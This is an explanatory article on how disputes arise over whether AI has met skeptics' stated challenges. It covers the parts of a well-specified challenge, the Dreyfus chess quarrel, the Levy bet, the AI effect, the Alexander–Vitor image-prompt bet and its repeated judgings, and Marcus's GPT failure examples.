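# Disputes over whether a skeptic's challenge to AI has been met

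## What a stated challenge is and how its verdict comes into dispute

Since artificial intelligence (AI) research began, skeptics have named things they say computers cannot do, and researchers have tried to build systems that do them. When a system appears to succeed, the two sides often disagree about whether it has. They may agree on what the system did but interpret the skeptic's original statement differently.

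One such disagreement ran through the autumn of 2026. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, set out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of generative AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on ten tasks they had drawn up together. On August 31, 2026, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Two days later, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that AI had solved "approximately zero" of the ten tasks. In October, Todd (2026) argued in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly all forecasters had underestimated AI progress over the previous 18 months.

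One of the ten tasks is to reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or conversation with a non-expert. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that Claude Opus 4.7 could rebuild a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines without access to the original code. The checks included tests the model never saw. Both sides could have these facts right and still disagree about the verdict. A proponent can point to the length and the hidden tests, while Marcus could reply that the model had an existing program to imitate, that passing tests is weaker than having no bugs, and that one toolkit does not amount to "reliably".

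A challenge is a public statement that AI cannot do a named thing, or will not do it by a named date. The skeptic states or defends this limit, and the proponent holds that a system has passed it or will pass it. These roles apply to a single dispute, since the same person can doubt one ability and expect another. Resolution means both the verdict on whether a system has met the challenge and the act of reaching that verdict. The resolution criteria are the written conditions for resolution. Much of the disagreement arises because the literal reading of a challenge, which is what its words require, differs from the intended reading, which is what its author wanted to test.

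### Three kinds of statement

People use the word "challenge" for three different kinds of statement, and evidence that refutes one kind can leave another untouched.

A claim of a limit in principle has the form "no such system can do this". It is refuted if any system of the stated kind ever genuinely succeeds, but failures never prove it, because a later system might succeed. A skeptic who makes such a claim therefore also needs an argument. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave an early one in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He argued that digital computers lack three human ways of handling information, and that significant progress in two of his four areas of intelligent activity would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort".

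In a dated prediction the skeptic claims only that AI will not do the thing by a certain time. A success before the deadline refutes the claim and a success the day after does not. A skeptic who wins has shown nothing about what is possible later. The Next Web (2022) printed an example from Marcus, who had offered Musk a $100,000 wager on five predictions, the first of which opens "In 2029, AI will not". Marcus also forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, as *2025 in AI predictions* records. Proponents make dated predictions too, and for them it is failure by the deadline that refutes. A date alone does not make a prediction checkable, though. The same collection lists Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human within a year, with the verdict "Mostly false, though jagged capabilities make evaluation difficult".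 ("Jagged" here means strong at some tasks and weak at others that look no harder.)

A probe is an example, such as a trick question or a picture to draw, that the skeptic picks because it should expose a weakness. The skeptic's claim is about the weakness, and the example stands in for many others like it, so solving that one example does little to refute the claim. Success on new examples that require the same ability, and that the system's developers could not have prepared for, would be stronger evidence. But skeptics often publish a probe saying only that AI cannot do it, and readers then take them to mean that AI cannot do it even in principle. That reading is understandable if the skeptic never explained what weakness the example was meant to expose.

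### Six parts of a complete challenge

For two people to be able to agree on a verdict in advance, the wording of a challenge has to settle six things:

- the task, meaning what the system has to do;
- the admissible system, meaning which models, added software and human help count as "AI";
- the conditions, such as what the system may have seen beforehand and how much time or money it may use;
- the threshold, meaning how well and how often it has to succeed;
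- the judge who decides;
- the date by which it has to happen.

When a proponent announces a success, skeptics tend to raise one of four objections. Each exploits a gap in one of these parts.

| Objection | Part with the gap | Question that the wording left open |
|---|---|---|
| The system had already seen the test | Conditions | What may the system have met in training? |
| Tools do not count | Admissible system | Which software and which human help belong to "AI"? |
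| One success is not reliability | Threshold | How many successes, in how many attempts? |
| Something deeper was meant | Task | Is the task the point, or a sample of some wider ability? |

The gaps are easiest to see in carefully written statements. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra made ten predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, and she scored them that August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Forecasts pose the same wording problem as challenges, and several of hers were still ambiguous.

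Contamination occurs when a system's training data contains test items or close copies of them, which leads to the objection that the system had already seen the test. Cotra tried to rule this out when she forecast how well AI would play a strategy video game. She chose Slay the Spire 2 because there is probably much more to memorize about the first game, and she assumed the model had not been trained on guides to the new one.

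The complaint about tools usually concerns a scaffold, software around a model that prompts it repeatedly, runs its code, stores notes or picks among its answers. For the video game Pokémon, Cotra allowed only a generic scaffold that gave the model no more help than one existing project did. This rule let her count the forecast as met once the model Fable had finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. It would also have let her exclude one group of Slay the Spire agents, because their developers seem to have tuned the scaffold heavily to that game.

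The verdict on those agents also depended on the threshold. They won 6 of 10 runs at the basic difficulty and none of 21 at a harder setting, which would have been enough if Cotra had asked only whether AI could win the game. They fell short because she had asked for a win rate comparable to that of a top player with 50 hours of practice. Her threshold was a test of reliability, meaning how often a system succeeds when the same kind of task comes up again. Even a numerical threshold can fail to settle a dispute if the measurement is imprecise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, had guessed that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By March the estimate for the leading model was about 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the data could not show whether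 the true figure was above or below 24.

"Something deeper was meant" is a complaint about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what people say it measures. A gap between a challenge's wording and its intent can help either the skeptic or the other side. One of Cotra's harder items was that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Several people objected that the agents could not explain their work well enough to write the paper. This put the item in doubt if read literally, but Cotra judged it "beaten in spirit" because she had mostly been thinking of the mathematics.

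None of the four objections concerns the judge or the date, but leaving either unspecified prolongs the other disputes. Cotra was her own judge, with help from two AI models, which gave different answers on whether any AI had yet organized a child's birthday party. One answered that it had probably happened without public documentation, and the other that it probably had not. Cotra leaned towards the second answer and marked the item unclear.

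Proponents often answer all such objections by accusing the skeptic of moving the goalposts, which means changing what counts as success after seeing the result. The accusation is sometimes fair, but if the original wording didn't cover the disputed point, the skeptic may be filling a gap rather than changing a rule. The best evidence either way is what the skeptic wrote before the result came in.

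### Dreyfus and the chess programs

An early quarrel of this kind grew out of a 1957 prediction by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI. He predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing, and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, later hired Dreyfus to evaluate the work that Simon and Allen Newell were doing there. Brey (2001) recounts that Dreyfus wrote a pessimistic report in 1964 and that RAND released it the next year over Simon and Newell's objections.

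The pages on chess in that report describe the state of the field. Dreyfus recounted that Newell, Shaw and Simon's program had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was equally critical of progress toward the theorem Simon had forecast. The cyberneticist W. R. Ashby had praised a program for discovering a new proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced the proof back to Pappus, around 300 AD. On this point it was the skeptic who held proponents to the literal wording of Simon's own forecast, specifically the words "important" and "new".

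In 1967 Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI, Richard Greenblatt's chess program, and lost. AI proponents treated the game as a refutation of his claim that computers could not play chess. Dreyfus replied that he had only described the programs of 1965. The wording of his claim supports him, since it is in the present tense and does not include the word "never". A magazine report of June 11, 1966, before the game, also supports him. According to *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, it reported his contention that no computer could yet play a decent game, though the "yet" may come from the later summary.

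The defence is incomplete, because Dreyfus did not present the chess failures as isolated facts. He promised to show "the common source of these seemingly unconnected difficulties", and traced them to a limit in principle on what anyone could program a digital computer to do. Chess was a test of that limit, so a program's success at chess was some evidence against him. The evidence was weak, because it was one game against a man who, as *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) notes, called himself a rank amateur. Dreyfus had not specified in his remark about amateur play how strong a program would have to be to threaten his argument, so each side could interpret the game its own way.

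The exchange was also personal. Papert (1968) accused Dreyfus of reviving "the old game of generating curious arguments" in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Its draft has a chapter headed "Liars?", on whether Simon had hidden his program's difficulties and whether he had implied that the chess prediction was almost realized. A reviewer of Dreyfus's later book in The New York Review of Books thought he had admitted the loss to Mac Hack "a trifle gracelessly". Simon's own forecast needed much less interpretation because it had a date and a threshold. No computer was chess champion at the end of 1967.

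### The Levy bet

In 1968 David Levy, a strong Scottish chess player, beat the computer scientist John McCarthy in a friendly game during an AI workshop in Edinburgh. McCarthy remarked that a program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that none would. Levy and Newborn (1982), in *The Levy Bet*, recall that their host, Donald Michie, immediately took half of the bet. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *David Levy*, Michie joined later, as did Seymour Papert, the critic of Dreyfus, and Ed Kozdrowicki of the University of California, and these additions more than doubled the stake.

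Chessprogramming wiki's *Levy versus Chess 1978* gives the terms of the bet, which were that no chess program would beat Levy in a tournament match within ten years. These short terms covered almost everything: any chess program was admissible, the games were held under tournament conditions, the match score was the threshold, and the deadline was explicit. The bettors hardly needed a judge, because the rules of chess determine who has won. The bet was about winning, so it did not matter whether a program understood the game or merely searched through moves.

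The Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* quotes Levy as saying that he saw no point in a formal match before 1977 because the programs were too weak. He then beat several, including Mac Hack by 2–0 in August 1978, according to a match history on PaperBackSwap. The deciding match took place in Toronto that August and September against Chess 4.7, which ran on a large mainframe. Sources disagree on the score. The Chesspedia's *Levy David Neil Lawrence (14.03.1945)* gives 3.5–1.5, while the history on PaperBackSwap gives 4.5–1.5, with one draw and one win for the program. Since 3.5 points are enough to win a six-game match, the lower figure may leave out a last game that could not change the result.

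Nobody seems to have disputed the verdict, but not all the losers paid promptly, according to a February 1979 letter from Levy reprinted on the Chessprogramming wiki. He reported that McCarthy, Michie and Papert had done so and that Kozdrowicki had not paid at all. Levy won a further five-year bet in 1984 and finally lost 0–4 to the program Deep Thought in 1989. McCarthy's expectation had come true, but eleven years too late to count under a dated bet.

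A looser remark of Levy's was remembered in two ways. By his own account, he told a group of programmers at a 1974 tournament in San Diego that they would not be able to make a computer play the ending of rook and pawn against rook correctly within a year. They bet him $100 and paid up the next year. Ken Thompson, who was also at the tournament, remembered Levy saying that computers would *never* play that ending. Thompson then worked on endgames for about ten years, using stored tables of the right moves instead of ordinary chess search. Levy had won a bet with a deadline, but Thompson set out to refute a claim that computers could not play the ending even in principle. When Levy made a similar bet with the Soviet programmer Vladimir Arlazarov in 1977, for a case of Scotch against a case of vodka, they agreed on an endgame expert, Yuri Averbakh, as arbiter. Levy lost that bet about a year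 later.

### The AI effect

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and critics replied that it had won by brute force, without understanding the game. This reaction is an example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer calling a task intelligent once a machine can do it. The saying known as Tesler's theorem sums up the effect as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" that other fields absorb AI's successes while AI researchers are left with only the problems they have not solved.

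The AI effect overlaps with moving the goalposts but can occur without it. Someone may grant that Deep Blue met the challenge of beating the champion and conclude that chess takes less intelligence than people used to think. This changes what they infer about intelligence from success at chess, but not their verdict on the challenge. They would be moving the goalposts only if they also denied that the computer did what the challenge required.

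Observers disagree about whether the habit is a bias. Some attribute it to a wish to keep a special role for humans. Others think the reclassification can reflect a real distinction, and this view has some merit, because learning how a machine does a task provides new information about what the task requires. Timing helps to tell the two cases apart. Dreyfus pointed out in 1965 that Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which had beaten a former Connecticut champion, searched a tree of moves and did not attempt to simulate human thinking. A skeptic who drew that distinction before computers mastered chess could invoke it more credibly in 1997 than one who first thought of it after Kasparov lost. *Summits and Goalposts* proposes a related test for present-day critics, which is whether a revised criterion yields new predictions or only protects the old conclusion.

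## A bet on picture prompts and its repeated judgings, 2022 to 2025

In June 2022, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a bet with a commenter called Vitor about whether AI-generated pictures would match their descriptions. This was harder to settle than David Levy's chess bet, which could be decided by the rules of the game, because somebody had to look at the pictures and judge them. The bet ran for three years, and Alexander twice announced that he had won.

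### The claim and the terms

Alexander had been trying to design stained glass windows with DALL-E 2, then OpenAI's newest image generator. The pictures usually contained the things he had asked for, but combined them wrongly. DALL-E 2 lacked what researchers call compositionality, the ability to put parts together in the way a description relates them. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors, and expected this to take a few months of research.

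Vitor thought the errors came from the lack of "an actual internal world model". In a comment quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Vitor wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me", meaning as hard as building a machine with general human intelligence. In the same post, Alexander explained why he was willing to bet against this. He had tried nine prompts that Gary Marcus had used to trip up the language model GPT-2 on a newer version of GPT-3, and counted between five and seven correct answers, depending on how strictly he graded them. Extrapolating from such cases, he forecast that in a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3, bigger but otherwise much the same, which would solve all of DALL-E 2's problems.

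The two worked out their terms in the comments on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander first offered $100 that an AI would be able to make one particular picture before 2025, a stained glass woman with a raven. Vitor wondered whether this got at the core issue, and then accepted on condition that the test became three out of five prompts of similar complexity in different domains. Alexander wrote the five:

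- in stained glass, a woman in a library who has on her shoulder a raven "with a key in its mouth";
- in oils, a man in a factory "looking at a cat wearing a top hat";
- as digital art, a child crossing a desert while "riding a llama with a bell on its tail";
- as a 3D render, an astronaut in space "holding a fox wearing lipstick";
- as pixel art, a farmer in a cathedral "holding a red basketball".

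On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image model either of them could access, chosen by Alexander, and generate ten images per prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". The loser would pay $100. If the two disagreed, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, would judge, with someone called Cassander in reserve.

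These terms cover all six parts of a complete challenge, from the task to the date, and were unusually careful for an internet argument. Most of the dispute came from vague words in them and from Alexander's decision not to wait for the date.

### An early claim of victory

Google announced two newer image models, Imagen and PARTI, in May and June 2022 but did not open them to the public. Alexander asked readers of Astral Codex Ten for help in *Open Thread 237* and eventually got his prompts run. That September he declared victory in the blog's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. By his count, Imagen succeeded on the cat, the llama and the basketball. PARTI succeeded on two prompts and got a third right in the eleventh image, one past the limit. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion succeeded on none.

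The bet was about a test on June 1, 2025, so strictly no result from 2022 could settle it. But the best model of 2025 was unlikely to be worse than those of 2022, so a real success in 2022 would have left little doubt about the later test, and the argument was therefore about whether the success was real.

Imagen would not draw people, so Alexander had replaced every human in the prompts with a robot. He wrote in 2025 that "we agreed" on this. Vitor replied in the comments on Astral Codex Ten that the two had never agreed to it and that Alexander "just did" it. The change mattered most for the farmer prompt. Alexander accepted a robot in a little hat as "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", arguing that asking for a robot had made it harder to get a farmer. Without this picture he would have had only two successful prompts, too few to win. He had been stricter with DALL-E 2, which he failed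 on the same prompt because its farmer stood in front of the cathedral instead of inside. He was open about both decisions, but they show how much discretion a judge with a stake in the bet had.

Many commenters thought he had claimed too much. Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, then had ten of its raters say whether each image accurately represented its prompt. On the cat prompt, nine accepted one image and seven accepted two others. They split five to five on the best llama image. Some who rejected it thought the round object at the llama's rear was a globe, not a bell, some were unsure whether it was attached to the llama, and some thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child. No rater saw lipstick on a fox or thought any of the robots looked like a farmer.

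The bet's terms did not say how many people had to find a picture correct. This did not affect the result here, because Alexander would have had only two of the three prompts he needed even if the tied vote on the llama picture had been counted in his favor.

Surge also had 20 raters compare Imagen's pictures with new ones from DALL-E 2, using the robot versions of the prompts. On the farmer prompt, they slightly preferred DALL-E 2. One rater noted that most of DALL-E 2's pictures had "farm elements", while Imagen had ignored the farmer completely. This weakens Alexander's excuse for the robot in the hat, because an older model made a better attempt at the farmer from the same awkward prompt.

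Alexander withdrew his claim on October 8, 2022, in an entry on Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes* page. In his notice to readers, which survives in Scene Wiki's *Edwin Chen*, he reported that most people thought one or two of the prompts had succeeded, and added "Sorry to Vitor and others". In 2025, however, Vitor complained that Alexander had apologized to "a bunch of famous people" and never to the person he had bet against.

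Vitor's more serious complaint was that Alexander had announced the result without asking whether Vitor agreed. Vitor woke up to hundreds of comments that treated the bet as over. Gwern was to judge only if the two bettors disagreed, but Vitor had no chance to disagree before the announcement. Alexander instead accepted the verdict of a company that the terms did not mention.

### Forecasting the judge

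Chen's role soon became semi-official. Alexander's prediction contest for 2023 included a question on whether an image model would win the bet that year. It appeared on the forecasting site Metaculus as *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality*, followed by the words "to Edwin Chen's satisfaction". The 85 forecasters put the chance at 90%. Users of prediction markets put it at 62%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

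Chen (2024) reported the results on January 8, 2024, in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*. His team had generated ten images per prompt with each of the two models, and five raters had scored them. None of Midjourney's 50 images passed. DALL-E 3 passed on the cat, with nine good images out of ten, and on the farmer, with two. It produced no good images for the other three prompts. This left DALL-E 3, which Alexander had predicted would solve everything, one prompt short of winning the bet.

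No plausible judge would have passed the llama or the raven, because the bell was never near the llama's tail and the key was never on the raven's body. The outcome therefore depended on the fox, where two of the ten images came close. In one, the fox wore lipstick but floated beside the astronaut, who was not quite holding it. In the other, the astronaut held the fox, but it was unclear what the red thing at its mouth was. The terms required a single image with every detail right, so the two could not be combined to count as a pass.

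Chen expected people to dispute this, so he showed the two images to workers who did not know the prompt. The descriptions he printed support him. Both descriptions of the first image have the fox floating. Of the two people who described the second, one saw a cherry coming out of the fox's mouth and the other saw its tongue. This is a good way to check a rater's judgment, because someone who has read the word "lipstick" will tend to see lipstick. It works less well when a describer doesn't mention something. Only one of the two descriptions of the first image mentions the lipstick, and Surge had treated such omissions as evidence in 2022, when it pointed out that nobody guessing at Imagen's prompts had mentioned lipstick or a cathedral.

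Metaculus resolved its question as "no", and some market users were furious. Alexander quotes one who asked "Are you kidding me?" and another who called Chen an asshole. Chen was an odd target, since he had described himself as an AI optimist and still expected Alexander to win by 2025. The forecasters had to predict both how good the models would be and how strict Chen would be. A close look at his first study would have given them reason to expect a strict reading of "in every particular", though a single miss does not show that 90% was a careless forecast.

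### The last two scorings

Nobody gave an official verdict in 2024, although the bet had probably been won by the end of that year. One reader said that an Imagen model had passed in September, but did not post the pictures. In December another writer published results from Imagen 3, with four images per prompt, and scored them 4/5, with only the raven wrong. Alexander, the interested party, was stricter this time and later gave the same images 3/5, because he could see no lipstick on the fox.

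Either score was enough to win. Alexander tried to reach Chen for confirmation and failed, and "in the absence of a grader" he let the bet run to its end. The terms named Gwern as grader, but after two rounds of Surge's ratings people had come to think of Chen as the judge. In January 2024 Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 311* had also misstated the deadline, describing the bet as being about what AI could do "before 2025". That was the deadline in Alexander's first offer, not the one the two bettors had agreed on.

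Alexander might well have lost under that first offer, which covered only the raven picture, the one prompt that both scorers of Imagen 3 marked as a failure. A reader who returned to the original comment thread almost three years after the bet also found that Imagen 3 handled the other four prompts perfectly but usually put the stained glass in a background window instead of making it the style of the whole picture. The first offer did not limit the number of attempts, though, so Alexander might still have got the raven picture by continuing to try.

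On June 1, 2025, a reader ran the prompts through GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that then generated ChatGPT's pictures. Alexander judged that it got all five right on the first try. Gwern agreed that Alexander had "clearly won the bet".

Gwern had some stake in the underlying argument, having written in *Scaling Image Generation Will Work* in 2022 that DALL-E 2's failures "all look soluble to me by pursuing just known techniques", which is close to the position Alexander was betting on. That would have been a reasonable objection to Gwern as judge if the result had been close, but it was not. A critic would have had to reject three of the five GPT-4o pictures to deny Alexander the win. Readers did find faults in them: the dark lines in the stained glass did not always join up as the metal strips between real panes would, the fox had no proper snout, the factory looked more like an old boiler room,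 and the ball was arguably orange. The reader who criticized the glass most still thought 4/5 a fair score.

Vitor did not contest the verdict, but thought in retrospect that the prompts had been "a bit too easy". Vitor admitted to having been too pessimistic about progress, "but not by a lot", and said that a two-year bet would have gone the other way. The limited record supports that last claim, since the last score published before June 2024 was Chen's 2/5. Vitor also held that AI was still very far from "truly solving the issue". In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus likewise granted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed mastery of compositionality.

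### Words that the scorers read differently

| Pictures from | Scorer | Score | Prompts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen, 2022 | Alexander | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| Imagen, 2022 | Surge AI, ten raters | 1/5 and a tie | cat (tie on llama) |
| DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Chen, five raters | 2/5 | cat, farmer |
| Imagen 3, December 2024 | the writer who published them | 4/5 | all but the raven |
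| Imagen 3, December 2024 | Alexander, in 2025 | 3/5 | cat, llama, farmer |
| GPT-4o, June 2025 | Alexander, with Gwern agreeing | 5/5 | all |

Different people twice scored the same pictures and reached different totals. Better image models made such disagreements less important, but clearer prompts could have prevented some of them.

One weakness of the bet was that its prompts were grammatically ambiguous. In "A man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat", either the man or the cat could be wearing the hat. Soon after Alexander announced the bet, a reader asked whether he and Vitor would give credit for a picture of the man in the hat, a child with a tail, or an astronaut in lipstick. The terms did not change. Surge's raters mostly assumed the cat wore the hat, but they noticed the ambiguity. One wrote that if the robot was supposed to wear the hat, DALL-E 2 had done much better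 than Imagen.

Alexander explained in 2025 that he wanted to see whether a model would draw something implausible on request, such as a fox wearing lipstick, when its training favoured the more plausible picture of a person wearing it. He had not meant to test grammar. A system that ignored the structure of the sentence would naturally put the hat on the man, so accepting the alternative readings would have rewarded the failure the bet was about. The wording "a cat that is wearing a top hat" would have removed the ambiguity without weakening the test.

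Other phrases were grammatically clear but had no sharp boundary. It was unclear, for example, how close to the tail a bell had to be, and Surge's raters rejected one llama because the bell was on its rump. The red basketball was the hardest to judge, since real basketballs are orange. In 2022 the raters marked down most of Imagen's balls for looking orange. In 2024 they still thought most of DALL-E 3's balls were too orange, but passed two images. Gwern accepted GPT-4o's ball "because of the overall yellow tint", appealing to color constancy, people's tendency to allow for the color of the light when judging an object's color.

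Measuring the color could have settled the point. One reader, arguing about the ball in a different AI picture, found that the ratio of red to green in its pixels was about 5, against 2.5 for the orange fur of the fox holding it. But requiring a fixed ratio would have ruled out the allowance for lighting that Gwern made, and that most people would make. For a $100 bet, it would have been simpler to choose an object with no usual color, such as a balloon.

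Scorers also had to decide whether the medium counted, and all of them treated it as if it did. Surge's raters objected that the fox pictures did not look like 3D renders, and Alexander rejected Imagen 3's raven because it was not stained glass. The terms required "the scene" to be correct, which could be read narrowly to mean only what the picture shows, so Alexander was stricter with himself than the wording required.

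The words "in every particular" set a strict standard, but the bet allowed ten attempts per prompt, so three good pictures out of 50 could win. A single good picture can be an accident. After seeing GPT-4o's results, Alexander came to agree that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which he wrote had been getting some prompts right "by coincidence".

The bettors had also not agreed on what to do if one of them thought the bet was already won before the date. Alexander first scored the pictures himself and then deferred to Chen, and Vitor had no part in either decision. Alexander could have sent the pictures to Vitor before publishing, and to Gwern if Vitor objected. The bettors had already agreed to rely on both Vitor and Gwern.

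## The view that a challenge met as worded has been met

Vitor accepted losing the picture bet but still held that AI was far from "truly solving the issue". On one view of such disputes, his acceptance settles the matter, and his remaining objection is a new challenge that needs its own terms. This view holds that a system meets a challenge if it does what the wording requires, under the conditions the wording sets, whatever the author hoped to test. The view concerns only whether a challenge was met, so someone can hold it and also believe that today's systems lack something important in human thinking.

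### Commitment in advance

Once a system succeeds at a task, people find out how it did so, and its method will always differ from a person's in some way. A skeptic who is allowed to decide at that point which differences matter never has to concede anything. The skeptic may be sincere, since a difference can come to seem important once it is known. Proponents of this view therefore want to hold people to what they wrote beforehand, when nobody knew which reading would be convenient.

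The rule is hard on skeptics who word their challenges carelessly. A skeptic who asks an AI for a correct picture, hoping to test whether it has a model of the world, must concede if it produces the picture, even if it has no such model. A proponent of the rule can answer that the skeptic chose the wording and is free to issue a better challenge after admitting that the first was met.

The same rule applies to predictions by AI's proponents. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in June 2024 that AI revenue would reach a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026. In March 2026, *How did Leopold do*, a review of his predictions that relied mostly on the model Claude, called this his clearest miss because the best figure so far was $60 billion. One reaction was that an error of less than a factor of two isn't bad, especially since it was not yet April. It was too early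 to call the prediction a miss, but $60 billion would not meet it as worded.

### What a failure and a success are each worth

In January 2020 Marcus published a set of easy questions that GPT-2 got wrong. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he called the results "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". A proponent will ask whether that conclusion about the whole approach still holds when a later system of the same kind gets the questions right.

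If systems that lack an ability are more likely to fail a question than systems that have it, they are also less likely to pass it. So if a failure supports the skeptic's claim, a success counts against it. A skeptic can avoid this only by saying that the question never had any bearing on the ability, in which case the failure was no evidence either.

A failure and a success need not be equally strong evidence, though. Suppose systems with common sense fail an easy question 1% of the time, and systems without it fail 40% of the time. A failure then multiplies the odds that a system lacks common sense by 40, while a success multiplies them by 0.60/0.99, or about 0.6. A skeptic can therefore reasonably give much more weight to one failure than to one correct answer. But ten correct answers to unrelated questions of this kind would cut the odds by a factor of about 150, provided the developers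 had not trained the system on the answers.

### Alexander's cycle and the six prompts

Alexander argued from a run of such successes in June 2022, in the Astral Codex Ten post that explained his bet with Vitor. He described a repeating cycle:

1. Someone releases a new AI and shows it doing amazing things.
2. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", shows that it fails at trivial tasks, and argues that these require true intelligence and not just clever pattern-matching.
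3. A few months or years later, a bigger pattern-matcher does those tasks.
4. The objectors find slightly less trivial tasks that the bigger system still fails, and argue that these are the ones that require true intelligence.

His first case was the GPT-2 questions, most of which a newer version of GPT-3 answered correctly. He also tried a similar question each time to check whether OpenAI had added Marcus's examples by hand, and concluded that it had not.

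Alexander's marking is easier to criticize. The newer model completed "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish". Alexander defended this by arguing that native English speakers in America don't tell each other that they are fluent in English. When he reworded the prompt to ask for the first language of someone from Trenton, the model gave English. His defence is plausible, but he chose that reading after seeing the result, which proponents want to stop skeptics from doing. He marked the original answer as doubtful, which is partly why his count was a range.

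The second case came from an August 2020 MIT Technology Review article in which Marcus and his collaborator Ernest Davis criticized GPT-3. Alexander tested the newer version on six of the failures they had published.

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Newer version in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cranberry juice with a little grape juice in it | The drinker dies | The drinker takes a sip | Right |
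| A table too wide for the doorway | Saw the door in half | Take the legs off the table | Right |
| A lawyer with stained trousers and a clean bathing suit | Wears the bathing suit to court | Wears it, but notes that this is not normal court attire | Half |
| A present for Jack, who already has a top | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | Wrong |
| Clothes left at the dry cleaner's | "I have a lot of clothes" | They are at the dry cleaner's | Right |
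| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | Drifts into the founding of a cremation association | The ash makes it more bitter, so the drinker pours it out | Right |

This made four clear successes, or 4.5 out of 6 with the half mark. Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* and did not dispute the four successes. He counted the lawyer as an example that had "stood the test of time".

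Alexander wrote that each of Marcus's examples "gets corrected within a year or two", which overstated his own scores, since two of these six had not been fully corrected. But he also wrote that Marcus might be right that GPT models lack some kind of intelligence that humans have, and that none of the examples bore on that. He drew a comparison with ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that would answer "Hello" with "Hello" even in the middle of a long conversation. A new version might fix this and still have nothing like human intelligence.

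The argument from this cycle is that if AI could do most of the tasks skeptics named in the past within a few years of their being named, it will probably do the same with a new task of the same sort. Alexander relied on this inference in the picture bet, which he won. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) applied it to AI as a whole. He wrote that a few years earlier most people had thought abilities such as writing code and reasoning through difficult math problems were "impenetrable walls", and that those who saw GPT-4 coming had simply trusted the trendlines.

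### What a rerun of old failures cannot detect

Marcus reported in a postscript that Davis had found a flaw in the six-prompt test. Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not notice any that the old version got right and the new one got wrong. Suppose two versions each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but the newer one has gained 15 and lost 15. A retest of the 40 old failures will show 15 improvements and no losses.

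Chance adds to the problem, because these models choose their words partly at random and even an unchanged model may get a question right on a second try. If GPT-3 had a 50% chance of answering each of the six questions correctly, a rerun would produce four or more correct answers about one time in three. If it had a 20% chance on each, that would happen under 2% of the time. Nobody can tell from one answer per question which figure is closer to GPT-3's actual chance.

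Davis then ran the full set of questions from the article on the newer version. He found fewer wildly wrong answers and some old errors corrected, but some answers had become worse. Overall, he found much less improvement than Alexander's result suggested. Marcus thought the success on the six "may have been a fluke". He gave no totals, so it is hard to say how much smaller the improvement was.

The objection weakens the claim that the models had improved a lot, but it does not change the fact that later models passed some examples that earlier ones had failed. Marcus agreed that a correct answer on any given example had become more likely between GPT-2 and GPT-3, but he denied that this came from a better model of the world.

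### LeCun's object on the table

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave an example that AI later met more completely. In a January 2022 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he argued that a machine could not be made intelligent by training it on text alone, because text contains only a tiny part of what one needs to know about the world. He said it is obvious that if you push a table, an object on it will move too, but he believed that no text in the world explained this. A machine trained on text, however powerful, even a "GPT 5000", was therefore "never going to learn about this".

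This challenge was clearer than most because it specified a limit in principle, the kind of system the limit applied to, and a reason for it. GPT-4, which OpenAI released about 14 months later, in March 2023, answered the question correctly.

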